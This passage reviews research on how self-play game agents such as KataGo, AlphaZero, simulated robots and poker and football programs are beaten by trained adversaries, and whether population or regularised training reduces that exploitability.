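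For KataGo's main run, the attacks did not clearly require a larger share of the victims' compute over time. Including the training of the versions they started from, the four cyclic adversaries used 10%, 13%, 13% and 9% of their victims' compute. Overcoming the last repair took 293 additional GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

Luck and training method partly explain this low figure. The big adversary started from one that could already beat a seeded network, and its training schedule was simpler than the continuous adversary's. The researchers think the continuous adversary may also have found, by chance, a narrow attack that was hard to improve. The low figure therefore does not prove that the May 2024 network was easier to attack than its predecessor.

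Iterated training produced better evidence that adversaries were taking more compute to train. The original adversary and its successors over nine rounds took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the compute used to train the victim, though some of that adversary training may have been unnecessary. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, about 3.6% of the victim's total.

The new adversaries allow a closer comparison because they attacked the repaired network more directly. The stall adversary used 2,434 GPU-days in total, slightly more than the original adversary's 2,223, but it won 5% of its games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original. This suggests that repeated training made it harder to find attacks that work against search. But this is only one attempt, and progress in such training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before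 it suddenly became effective against deep search.

The repair offered little protection at low visit counts. The atari adversary won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the unrepaired network.

### Too little variety or no general rule

These results may mean that the network could learn to judge loops correctly, but the added examples were too few and too similar. Training the nine adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims' defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore see the compute needed to find attacks as the bottleneck, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program.

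The added examples may lack variety more than quantity. KataGo's training adds about one new example for every four training steps, so the victims' 256 million steps correspond to roughly 64 million examples, of which about six million would have come from games against adversaries. In the main run, seeded games would have supplied between one and four million examples by May 2024. But these examples came from a few related adversaries or from positions that people had already found. Loop fights vary so much that even millions of examples could leave out many kinds.

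Some of the learning also carried over to attacks that were not in the training data. None of the nine victims had trained against the continuous adversary, yet the victims of the first four rounds defended against it progressively better. The adversary won only 5% of its games against the ninth victim. A network that had only memorised particular attacks probably would not improve in this way.

The other explanation is that the network cannot learn the general rule from this kind of data. The victims stopped improving against the continuous adversary after the fourth round, although they faced five more adversaries. The ninth adversary's attack also worked against KataGo's seeded network of December 2023, winning 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Two networks trained on different sets of loops therefore kept a similar weakness, which would be surprising if either had learned how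 loops work. By contrast, an amateur who knows one defence can use it against nearly all these attacks.

The forum participant who tested KataGo's loop positions saw evidence for both views. The network's estimates for many positions rose and fell together, which could mean it was learning a few shared ideas. But a loop also changes which shapes count as eyes, so the network would have to relearn many local patterns even if it had learned the main idea. The participant also compared training on the seeded games to practising a problem once and then not seeing it again for several hundred games.

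The partial transfer is evidence against the strongest version of the second reading, that training on loops can teach the network only separate tricks. The first reading is hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on training data that wasn't varied enough. The experiments do show that these networks generalise poorly from the loops they train on. Rarity explains why the error persists in ordinary self-play, but not why it remains after training on so many examples.

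Researchers could distinguish the readings by training three copies of a network on the same number of loop games, using games from one independently trained adversary for the first copy, ten for the second and a hundred for the third, and then attacking each copy with the same compute. If robustness kept improving with the number of adversaries, a lack of variety in the training games would be the main limitation. If it levelled off early, as it did against the continuous adversary, the network or the training method would be the more likely obstacle.

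The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, so a hundred like it would take about 140,000 GPU-days, more than three times the compute used to train KataGo up to May 2024. A test requiring less compute could use a program to generate loops with different sizes, eyes and liberties, leave one kind out of training, and check whether the network evaluates that kind correctly.

### KataGo since 2024

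There seems to be no published attack on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues did not attack KataGo's strongest network. The first 28-block network came out that May, but they chose the 18-block design because their attack software did not support the larger one. A much larger 40-block network followed in April 2026.

These later networks have had more opportunity to learn about loops. By mid-2026, the strongest network in KataGo's log had been trained on about 5.9 billion examples. Since loop seeding began, the run had added about 2.3 times as many examples as it had added by May 2024. If the seeded share stayed the same, the number of examples from loop games grew by a similar factor.

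The best available evidence on the newer convolutional networks is still Wu's remark to Go Magic that the problem was unsolved, but he gave no win rates.

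## Whether self-play agents in other games and with other networks are exploitable

In Go, self-play programs lose to cyclic attacks whether they use convolutional networks or a transformer. If self-play makes programs exploitable regardless of their network, agents trained by self-play in other games should also lose to opponents trained only to beat them. Researchers have tested this in simulated robotics, but hardly at all in chess.

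### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots in four two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In the two sumo games, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants", a robot wins by staying up after its opponent falls.

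The victims came from an earlier project, where they had learned by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The runner used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer combines all the numbers from the previous one. The other victims used LSTMs, the type of network in Zhou and Riis's Nim programs. None of these networks uses convolution, and the victims act without searching ahead.

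The adversary trained for about eight hours on four processor cores. Its 20 million training steps were less than 3% of its victim's. It received a reward only for winning, and it could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of the victim's network.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beat the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In humanoid sumo, an adversary that falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of its games against one victim, which kept falling over while trying to tackle it, but only 62% and 45% against two others, which normal opponents beat more often.

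Unfamiliarity with an opponent was usually not enough to cause these failures. A robot that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. But in Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%, so some of those victims played badly against almost any unusual opponent.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

The adversary may have won by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They did not change the runner's network or the adversary.

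| What the runner receives | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's real position | 47% | 86% |
| A fixed position | 78% | 1% at most |

The runner does worse against a normal blocker when it cannot observe its opponent's position, but against the adversary it does far better without that information, winning 99% of the time. The adversary therefore wins because of how its posture affects the runner's network. The edited Go boards give similar evidence about KataGo, since breaking a loop corrects its evaluation without changing who is winning.

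Training the runner further against this adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. The runner had become harder to confuse, so Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing population of opponents.

The attack worked much less well on the ants. All the sumo victims used LSTMs and learned by self-play, so neither is enough to explain why the humanoids were easier to beat. Gleave and colleagues think the number of inputs an adversary controls matters. The victim's inputs include 24 numbers from the opponent's joints in humanoid sumo and 15 in ant sumo. But the bodies differ in other ways too, and a robot on four legs should be harder to topple. The attack's weaker results also do not prove that the ants had no weakness.

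### Why weaker victims are a weaker test

These robots play far below human level. A person would walk past an opponent lying on the floor. Losses by such weak players need no special explanation, whereas KataGo's are puzzling because it beats every professional and still misses a danger that amateurs see.

The robots are also easier to exploit because they have to balance. Wang and colleagues point out that in these simulations an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A small error in one joint can make a humanoid fall and lose. In Go, a slightly worse move usually loses only a few points. KataGo loses its loop only after failing to respond to the threat over many moves, even though it searches before each one.

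The robots' low skill makes the result less surprising, but it does not affect the point about architecture, because an agent without convolution, trained by self-play, still had a weakness that an adversary could find with little training. It is uncertain whether the same weakness would have survived if the robots had trained until they moved as well as people do.

### The attack on a copy of AlphaZero

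*Approximate exploitability* includes a much stronger victim. Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries in several games, first checking their method on opponents whose weaknesses they could calculate or estimate, such as players who move at random or always fold at poker. Their only victims trained in the AlphaZero style were two Go programs.

As in the attack on KataGo, the adversary's search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The standard AlphaZero copy lost about 20% of its games when attacked directly at 800 simulations per move. Timbers and colleagues then used a curriculum in which the victim's simulations per move increased from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This raised the adversary's win rate to "around 90%". They don't state in the text which search budget that figure applies to, but Wang and colleagues read their graph as showing 90% against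 AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a 65% win rate means the victim's exploitability is at least 0.30.

Nobody outside DeepMind can measure how strong this victim was. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by linking it through other programs to human players:

| Link to human players | Estimated strength of AlphaZero at 800 visits |
|---|---|
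| GNU Go, a weak program | Among the top 300 players |
| Pachi, a stronger program, with 100,000 simulations | About the top 100 |
| Pachi with 10,000 simulations | Close to the world's best player |
| AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol | Slightly stronger than Lee |

The estimates disagree because they depend on results being transitive and because the gaps in strength between the programs are huge. But the estimates do put the victim at professional level, far above the robots.

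The copy of AlphaZero used a convolutional network, so this attack cannot show whether the weakness came from the architecture or from self-play training. The attack is still relevant to whether loops are the only problem. The 2020 adversary's trick of passing on an almost full board resembles the pass attack on KataGo. An early version of the paper showed one finished board, which does not look like the capture of a large loop. The version published in 2022 does not describe the games, so its stronger adversary may have won in another way.

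This uncertainty affects a broader argument in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* and the discussion below it. The argument is that two teams found distinct exploits in different programs, which is strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is itself vulnerable. A reader objected that nobody had shown the exploits to be distinct. If the AlphaZero adversary also relied on passing, a simple rule against early passes might have stopped it, as it did for KataGo, and a new adversary might then have learned to exploit loops. Whether or not the exploits are distinct, both programs combine convolution with self-play, so the argument applies to that combination.

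### The same network with a different training target

Timbers and colleagues also attacked TD25, a second AlphaZero program whose value output learned to predict its own estimate 25 steps later instead of the final result of the game.

TD25 won about 77% of its games against the standard version but was easier to exploit. Without the curriculum, the adversary won roughly 40% of its games against TD25, twice its win rate against the standard version.

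This comparison is more useful than most for finding causes because the game, the search and the type of network stayed the same. It suggests that the training target affects exploitability, and that a change that strengthens a program can make it less robust. One possible reason is that TD25 can train the network on its own errors. If the network misjudges a group for 50 moves, its estimate 25 steps later is also wrong, while the final result may sometimes reveal the mistake.

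The gap may partly reflect how quickly the adversary learned. The curriculum produced much higher win rates, so the direct attacks were far from a best response, and a better attack might have worked equally well against both versions.

### A poker program without a neural network

Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, chooses its bets using counterfactual regret minimisation rather than a neural network. Two strategies repeatedly play each other and adjust a table according to how much better other actions would have done. In small poker games, the method approaches a Nash equilibrium.

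Timbers and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 version of Slumbot as closely as they could and trained an adversary against it. The adversary won an average of 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), more than the 0.75 it would have won against a player who folded every hand.

Full no-limit poker has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, too many to store in a table. Programs like Slumbot therefore solve a simplified game in which they treat similar hands or bet sizes as the same. An opponent can look for hands or bet sizes that the program should have treated differently. A neural network also treats some positions alike when it should not, so both kinds of program could fail to distinguish rare exceptions. But poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program that bluffs at the wrong rate is exploitable even if it recognises every situation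 correctly. Slumbot's losses show that a strong game program can be exploitable without deep learning, but Slumbot and KataGo may fail for different reasons.

### Football from unusual starting points

Researchers can also look for an agent's weaknesses by searching for game situations it handles badly, instead of training a new opponent. Samvelyan (2024) did this in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* with TiZero, a program that learned simulated football through self-play and controls a whole team.

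The method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups starting situations by which cell the ball is in. For each cell and each of several reference policies, it stores the situation with the highest regret found so far, where regret is how much better the reference policy does than TiZero from the same start. It then makes small changes to a stored situation, plays out the new version, and keeps it if its regret is higher. Over many rounds, this produces a map of TiZero's mistakes, one of which involves the offside rule.

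If even a weaker policy handles a situation better than TiZero does, TiZero could have played it better, and its training left the mistake uncorrected. Self-play that rarely reached such situations would produce mistakes like this.

But MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere. A real opponent would have to bring about the same situation through play, which might be impossible against TiZero. Ju and colleagues' test on ready-made loops has the same limitation.

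### When an attacker takes moves away

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, reports another kind of failure in self-play agents. An attacker deletes legal actions from the victim's list before the victim chooses, but must always leave at least one. The victims include Q-learning agents, which store the value of every action in a table, and several agents with small neural networks. They played two games on a grid and versions of poker with between 6 and 5,531 decision situations for the victim.

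An attacker trained to choose which actions to delete did much more damage than random deletion. In versions of Leduc, a small poker game with two rounds of betting, neural agents lost between 2.2 and 4.8 times as much under the trained attacker as under random deletion. In the largest version, they lost 3.00 chips per hand instead of 0.63. In a game on a five-by-five grid, where one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to intercept it, the victim's average reward fell from 0.70 to −0.58 under the trained attacker and to 0.04 under random deletion. Both players see everything in the grid game, so the effect does not depend on hidden cards.

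This is a different threat from the cyclic attack, whose adversary only places stones or passes. Taking actions away changes the game itself. Let V be the victim's value under perfect play in the original game, V′ its value after the deletions, and u what the victim actually earns. Its shortfall is

$$V - u = (V - V') + (V' - u)$$

The first bracket is the value that even a perfect player loses under the new rules, and the second is the value the victim loses through its own mistakes. When an opponent plays by the original rules, V′ equals V, so the victim loses value only through its mistakes.

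Kuhn poker, with its three cards, shows how much this matters. In Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the first player loses some or all of its chances to bet or call, and a Q-learning agent continues to train:

| What the first player may do | Value under perfect play | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.056 | −0.034 |
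| Everything except open with a bet | −0.056 | −0.065 |
| Only check, then fold to any bet | −1 | −0.926 |

The restriction in the middle row does not hurt the first player in theory, because one of the optimal strategies in Kuhn poker never opens with a bet. In the last row, the opponent can bet every time and collect the first player's initial chip. No learning method could prevent this, because the first player has no choices left.

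Random moves explain the small gap between −1 and −0.926. The learning agents moved at random 15% of the time, so the opponent failed to bet in about 7.5% of hands. In those hands the players compared cards, which is even on average, so the expected result is −0.925. A neural agent that moved at random only 1% of the time should get −0.995, and it got −0.994.

Kujur calls this outcome a Nash equilibrium of the reduced game and attributes the collapse to the two sides adapting to each other. Against an opponent that kept its old strategy, the first player lost only 0.228 per hand. The opponent therefore has to learn to take advantage of the new rules, but any opponent trained to beat the restricted player would learn to do so, even without self-play.

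*When Actions Disappear* also claims that self-play makes the damage worse, but the evidence is weak. In Kuhn poker, the victim averaged −0.975 in self-play and −0.841 against a fixed opponent, with margins of error of 0.09 and 0.36. In Leduc, a table-based victim averaged −2.65 when it continued training under the deletions and −2.71 when it started again from scratch, so habits learned before the deletions do not explain the loss. Leduc is small enough to calculate V′ for the restricted game, which would show how much of the loss came from mistakes. Until that is done, these experiments provide little evidence about whether self-play leaves errors that a legal opponent could exploit.

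Another attack on KataGo also goes beyond legal play. According to Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues added two chosen moves to a board and found that KataGo then played badly with fewer than 50 visits, although a search of 800 visits barely changed its estimate of who was winning. An attacker who could force moves on KataGo would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

### Chess

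Chess would be a good place to look for a weakness that does not depend on convolution, because the leading self-play engine, Leela Chess Zero, has used a transformer since 2022. Matovic (2024), in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes its developers as saying that their best transformer, BT4, is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than their best convolutional network, T78, when both play without search. A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 85%.

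No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers trained an adversary to beat Leela Chess Zero by legal moves. In a Reddit discussion that xutw21 posted, one of the researchers behind the Go attack wrote that the team planned to try a similar attack on Leela, but no result has appeared. Timbers and colleagues tested their method in chess only against a player that moves at random, and the method achieved about 90% of the possible score.

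The other chess evidence concerns single positions. Joshi's pawn move to d6 shows that a chess network can badly misjudge a position its training games avoid, though in that example an ordinary search finds the error. An adversary would need to find errors that the engine's search doesn't correct and steer the game to them. Chess may contain few such errors, or nobody may have looked hard enough.

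Leela's older networks would allow a fairly clean test of whether the network affects exploitability. Its first transformer, BT1, was about as strong as T78. Researchers could freeze both, give them the same number of visits, and train an adversary against each with equal compute. Because the game and the level of play would be the same, a large difference in how quickly the adversaries started winning would point to the network as the cause, provided BT1 and T78 had learned from similar games. If both resisted, that would be evidence against the idea that AlphaZero-style training generally leaves weaknesses that take as little compute to exploit as KataGo's.

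### Changing the network and the game together

The robots are the only neural-network agents in this section that have no convolution, learned by self-play and lost to a trained opponent that followed the rules. Their losses extend the finding from the Go transformer to a setting without a board, stones or tree search. But the Go transformer is better evidence about architecture, because it played the same game as KataGo and lost to the same kind of attack.

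The robots differ from KataGo in their network, game, level of skill and training opponents, so a shared cause is hard to establish. Both fail in situations that were rare in their training games, but the same could be said of nearly any failure of a learned system. The failures otherwise have little in common. The runner loses its balance because of its opponent's posture, while KataGo rates a doomed group as safe.

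These studies also don't include a victim trained without self-play. Researchers could test whether self-play matters for the robots by training two runners with the same network architecture, one against its own past opponents and the other against varied hand-programmed blockers, and then attacking both. If the second runner were just as easy to beat, the weakness would more likely come from the network or from the difficulty of keeping a humanoid upright. Zhou and Riis's Nim experiments also don't show whether self-play causes the weakness, because their LSTMs sometimes failed to learn parity even from correct answers.

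Evidence from other games therefore supports the claim that a self-play agent can have a weakness that takes little compute to find even if its network does not use convolution. It gives much less support to the claim that self-play is the common cause. The two closest comparisons suggest that other factors also matter. Humanoid agents were easier to beat than ant agents with the same kind of network and training, and AlphaZero became easier to exploit when only the target for its value output changed.

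## What happens when programs train against more than themselves

If self-play makes programs exploitable, the same network should become harder to exploit when trained differently. Self-play can cycle through the same strategies because each version responds only to the latest one. Game theory offers several ways to avoid this. A program can train against the average of its past opponents (fictitious play), against a growing population of opponents (policy-space response oracles, or PSRO), or against itself with restrained updates (regularised learning).

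### Responding to the average of the past

In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones:

$$\bar\pi_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\pi_k, \qquad \pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \bar\pi_t)$$

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock. When two choices are equally good, the player takes the one used less often so far:

| Round | Choice | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
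|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |

Before round 4, for example, the past choices are one rock and two papers. Paper would beat the rock and draw twice, while scissors would beat both papers and lose to the rock. Each averages a third of a point, so the player breaks the tie by taking scissors, the unused choice.

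The average approaches an even mix, and its exploitability is 0.01 after 100 rounds. The latest choice never improves, because some reply always beats it. The average is therefore the useful result of fictitious play. In a longer game, a player follows the average by picking one past version at random before the game and using it throughout.

Progress can be slow. If the player repeated the current choice whenever there was a tie, exploitability after ten rounds would be 0.30 instead of 0.10. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran fictitious play with exact best responses on a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. After 512 rounds, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.29, while the best table-based methods were below 0.001.

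In a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate a best response, so each round would require training a new adversary. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) needs less computation because it trains two networks side by side. One learns to beat the average opponent, and the other learns to imitate how the first has played over time.

Programs can approximate this with less compute by playing against randomly chosen old versions of themselves. The simulated robots that Gleave's team attacked in 2019 had trained this way, yet one of them, a runner, lost 86% of its games against an adversary that lay on the ground. The old versions it trained against apparently didn't include anything like that adversary.

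### Growing a population

PSRO chooses its opponents more deliberately. It starts with one or more policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play all the policies in the population against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a mix of existing policies that no policy in the population beats on average.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mix.
4. Add it to the population.

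In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the next policy added is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between the two is to always play paper, and the next policy added is scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

The process found the solution after adding only two policies, but exploitability stayed at 1 until it added the second. In a larger game, a population can likewise look strong in its own payoff table while a missing strategy beats the whole mix. With exact best responses, PSRO eventually finds every strategy it needs, though in some games this takes exponentially many rounds. With trained responses, the process can also stop because the learner fails to find a strategy that beats the mix, even though one exists.

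### Restraining the updates

Regularised learning keeps the program playing against itself but changes how far it moves after each round. One such method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)}{\eta}\Big]$$

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours actions that do well against the current opponent. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference ρ, which often gives every legal action equal probability, and a larger α strengthens this pull. The third limits the change from the previous policy, and a larger η allows a bigger change.

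One can work out the effect on rock-paper-scissors. When the policy is close to the even mix, an update against a copy of itself multiplies its distance from that mix by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

Without the pull (α = 0), this factor is above 1 for every step size, so the policy spirals outwards. With α = 0.2, the distance shrinks by about 5% per update at a step size of η = 0.5 but grows by 25% at η = 3. Regularisation therefore works only if the step size is small enough for the strength of the pull.

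In rock-paper-scissors the even mix is also the equilibrium, so the pull towards it does no harm. In most games the pull keeps the policy away from the equilibrium, so designers have to weaken it or move the reference as training goes on. DeepNash, which DeepMind built for Stratego in 2022, moves the reference. It penalises departures from the current reference policy, trains until play has roughly settled, and then uses the resulting policy as the next reference.

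Unlike the other two methods, regularisation produces a single final policy that is ready to play. It also complicates the question of whether self-play makes programs exploitable, because a regularised program still trains only against itself.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known program trained against a population is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

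AlphaStar first learned from human games and then trained in a league with three kinds of agent, as *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains. The main agents, which become the final program, play against themselves and all the other agents in the league. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. League exploiters play against the whole league and look for weaknesses that its members share. Each agent picks its opponents according to how often they beat it.

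According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a main exploiter enters the pool of saved opponents once it wins often enough or has trained for a set time, then restarts from scratch or from an earlier network. It is much like the adversary that beat KataGo, except that its victim keeps training and can learn from losing.

Training against the exploiters seems to have given AlphaStar some specific defences. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, the professional player Dario Wünsch describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, attributed this to reinforcement learning, but "especially" to the exploiters.

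AlphaStar's ranking measures its strength against people who had not trained specifically to beat it, and the program also benefited from human games, so the ranking can't be used to determine how much the league reduced exploitability. A fair test would be to freeze the finished program and a self-play version with the same network, then train a new adversary against each.

A league also needs exploiters that are good enough. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power and found that one full training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training continued. This would be a serious obstacle in Go, because the cyclic adversary needed nearly 500 million training steps to win consistently against deeper search.

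### Populations of opponents in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained a protagonist against n opponents that had the same architecture but different random starting parameters. The protagonist and the opponents took turns training, each for 25 million steps. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary self-play agents for the same number of steps with the same learning algorithm. They then froze the agents and trained new adversaries against them for up to 50 million steps.

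One of the games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Each player sees only part of the grid. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat self-play agents, and almost twice as many to beat an agent that had trained with 80 opponents.

The defence trained 81 agents for about two billion steps in total, but a successful attack still took fewer than 30 million, or about 1.5% of that number. Against self-play, the share was up to 60%. Training with a population made attacks harder in absolute terms, but they needed much less training relative to the defence.

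Adversaries that kept training also ended up beating the population-trained agents on average, but their average results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that unstable adversary training caused this decline. The self-play agents also varied widely in how easy they were to exploit. With five trained agents per method and three adversaries for each agent, the average depends heavily on a few runs.

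The second game, Simple Push, gave a clearer result. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor tries to work this out from the defender's movements. The researchers found no successful attack until they added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 meaningless signals. This gave the adversary another way to confuse its victim, and as the defender it scored almost twice as much as an ordinary self-play opponent.

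Training against two opponents removed most of this advantage. An adversary now had to train for at least as many steps as its victim to outperform the victim's training opponents. Training against 16 opponents worked no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave think the game has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that the choice of opponents can affect exploitability when the network stays the same. They do not separate the effect of the opponents from the effect of the positions those opponents create. The researchers also did not run self-play with 81 times as much training, although they argue that more self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has converged.

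The result is harder to apply to Go. Both of the other games hide information, so a player with predictable habits may be exploitable even without misjudging anything. In Go, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo learned separately, yet all misjudged large loops. A population of programs that differed only in their random starting parameters might therefore share the same blind spot, however many programs it contained. To expose it, the population would need exploiters, or opponents that had learned from something other than ordinary self-play.

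### A league that a new exploiter still beats

*FightLadder* (2024) compares more training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the character Ryu. Zihan Ding's thesis *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) includes the same results. All the methods used PPO as the underlying learning algorithm, with the same settings, and started from the same kind of policy, which had trained against the game's built-in opponent.

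The closest method to ordinary self-play was independent learning, in which a left-hand and a right-hand player train against each other's current version. A variant makes one side learn much more slowly than the other. The researchers chose the highest-rated agents from each method, froze them, and trained a new PPO exploiter against each until it stopped improving:

| Training method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | Elo rating, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
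|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent, at two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |

The exploiters beat every agent at least 88% of the time. Ding's thesis concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can make agents more robust, but this conclusion rests on the comparison with the agent in the last row, labelled "PPO" in the original. That agent trained only against the built-in opponent, not by self-play. Compared with independent learning, the league did slightly better on the left and slightly worse on the right. These differences are within the reported margins of up to five percentage points.

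The league produced much stronger agents. Its left-hand player was rated 600 points above the independent learner, yet a new exploiter beat both almost every time. At one stage of training, the league's current left-hand main agent beat nearly every opponent in its own population. That record poorly predicted its results against an outside opponent, just as KataGo's rating did not show its weakness to the cyclic attack.

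None of the programs played at a high level. The built-in opponent beat most of them, and people could win fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment, so these failures are less surprising than KataGo's. The experiment also gave the methods very different amounts of training. But the league had about 14 times as many steps as independent learning, so a lack of training does not explain why the league failed to do clearly better.

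### Well-tuned self-play against equilibrium methods

A method tested against trained exploiters can look robust only because the exploiters were weak. Rudolph's team avoided this problem by choosing games small enough to calculate the best response exactly. One was liar's dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 by 3 Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

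The researchers compared seven learning methods:

- NFSP, based on fictitious play.
- PSRO.
- ESCHER, based on the same kind of regret minimisation as the poker program Slumbot.
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash.
- PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, three simpler methods that improve a policy directly through self-play.

All the methods used a fully connected network with three layers of 512 units. For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three runs each, then repeated the best five with ten new runs each. The total was 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

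The three simpler self-play methods were the least exploitable overall. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO mostly failed, and in the four board games half of its settings gave an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, where 1 is the maximum. Magnetic mirror descent reached roughly 0.14 in one of the tic-tac-toe games and 0.20 in one of the Hex games when the researchers checked their code.

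In one version of Hex, the first player can always win without randomising, so a program needs only a correct set of moves rather than a mix of policies. This makes the game especially relevant to Go. PSRO found the winning solution in some runs but missed it in others with the same settings. Training against a population may therefore fail to produce an unbeatable policy even when it could in principle do so.

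This is strong evidence against the claim that training a program against copies of itself must make it more exploitable than the alternatives would. It also suggests why earlier comparisons often favoured the alternatives. The self-play methods worked best with an unusually large bonus for keeping their choices random, between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software ranged from 0 to 0.01. Researchers who kept the defaults might have blamed self-play for poor results caused by the setting.

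Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Four of the five games are similar, many variants of each older approach were not tested, and all methods probably needed more than 10 million steps. They also expected self-play to perform best before they tuned the competing methods, so they published every run. The successful methods were still exploitable, so the results support careful self-play over these alternatives but do not show that it solves the problem.

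They also do not show that KataGo's kind of self-play is safe. AlphaZero's loss has no bonus for random play, although its search adds noise to the moves it considers. More randomness might help a Go program find positions it would otherwise avoid, but it is unlikely to produce a long plan such as capturing a large loop.

### Stratego and the test that is missing

DeepNash and its successor Ataraxos show how far regularised self-play can go in a large game. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on the Gravon website in 2022. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that its opponents there were well below the top human level. Those opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable trick. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games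 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which uses transformer networks and also learned from games against itself. They began training with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduced both. For the network that chooses moves, they lowered the pull towards random play from 0.05 to about 0.002. When they lowered it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

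Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare, and he received $100 for each win on top of his fee. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

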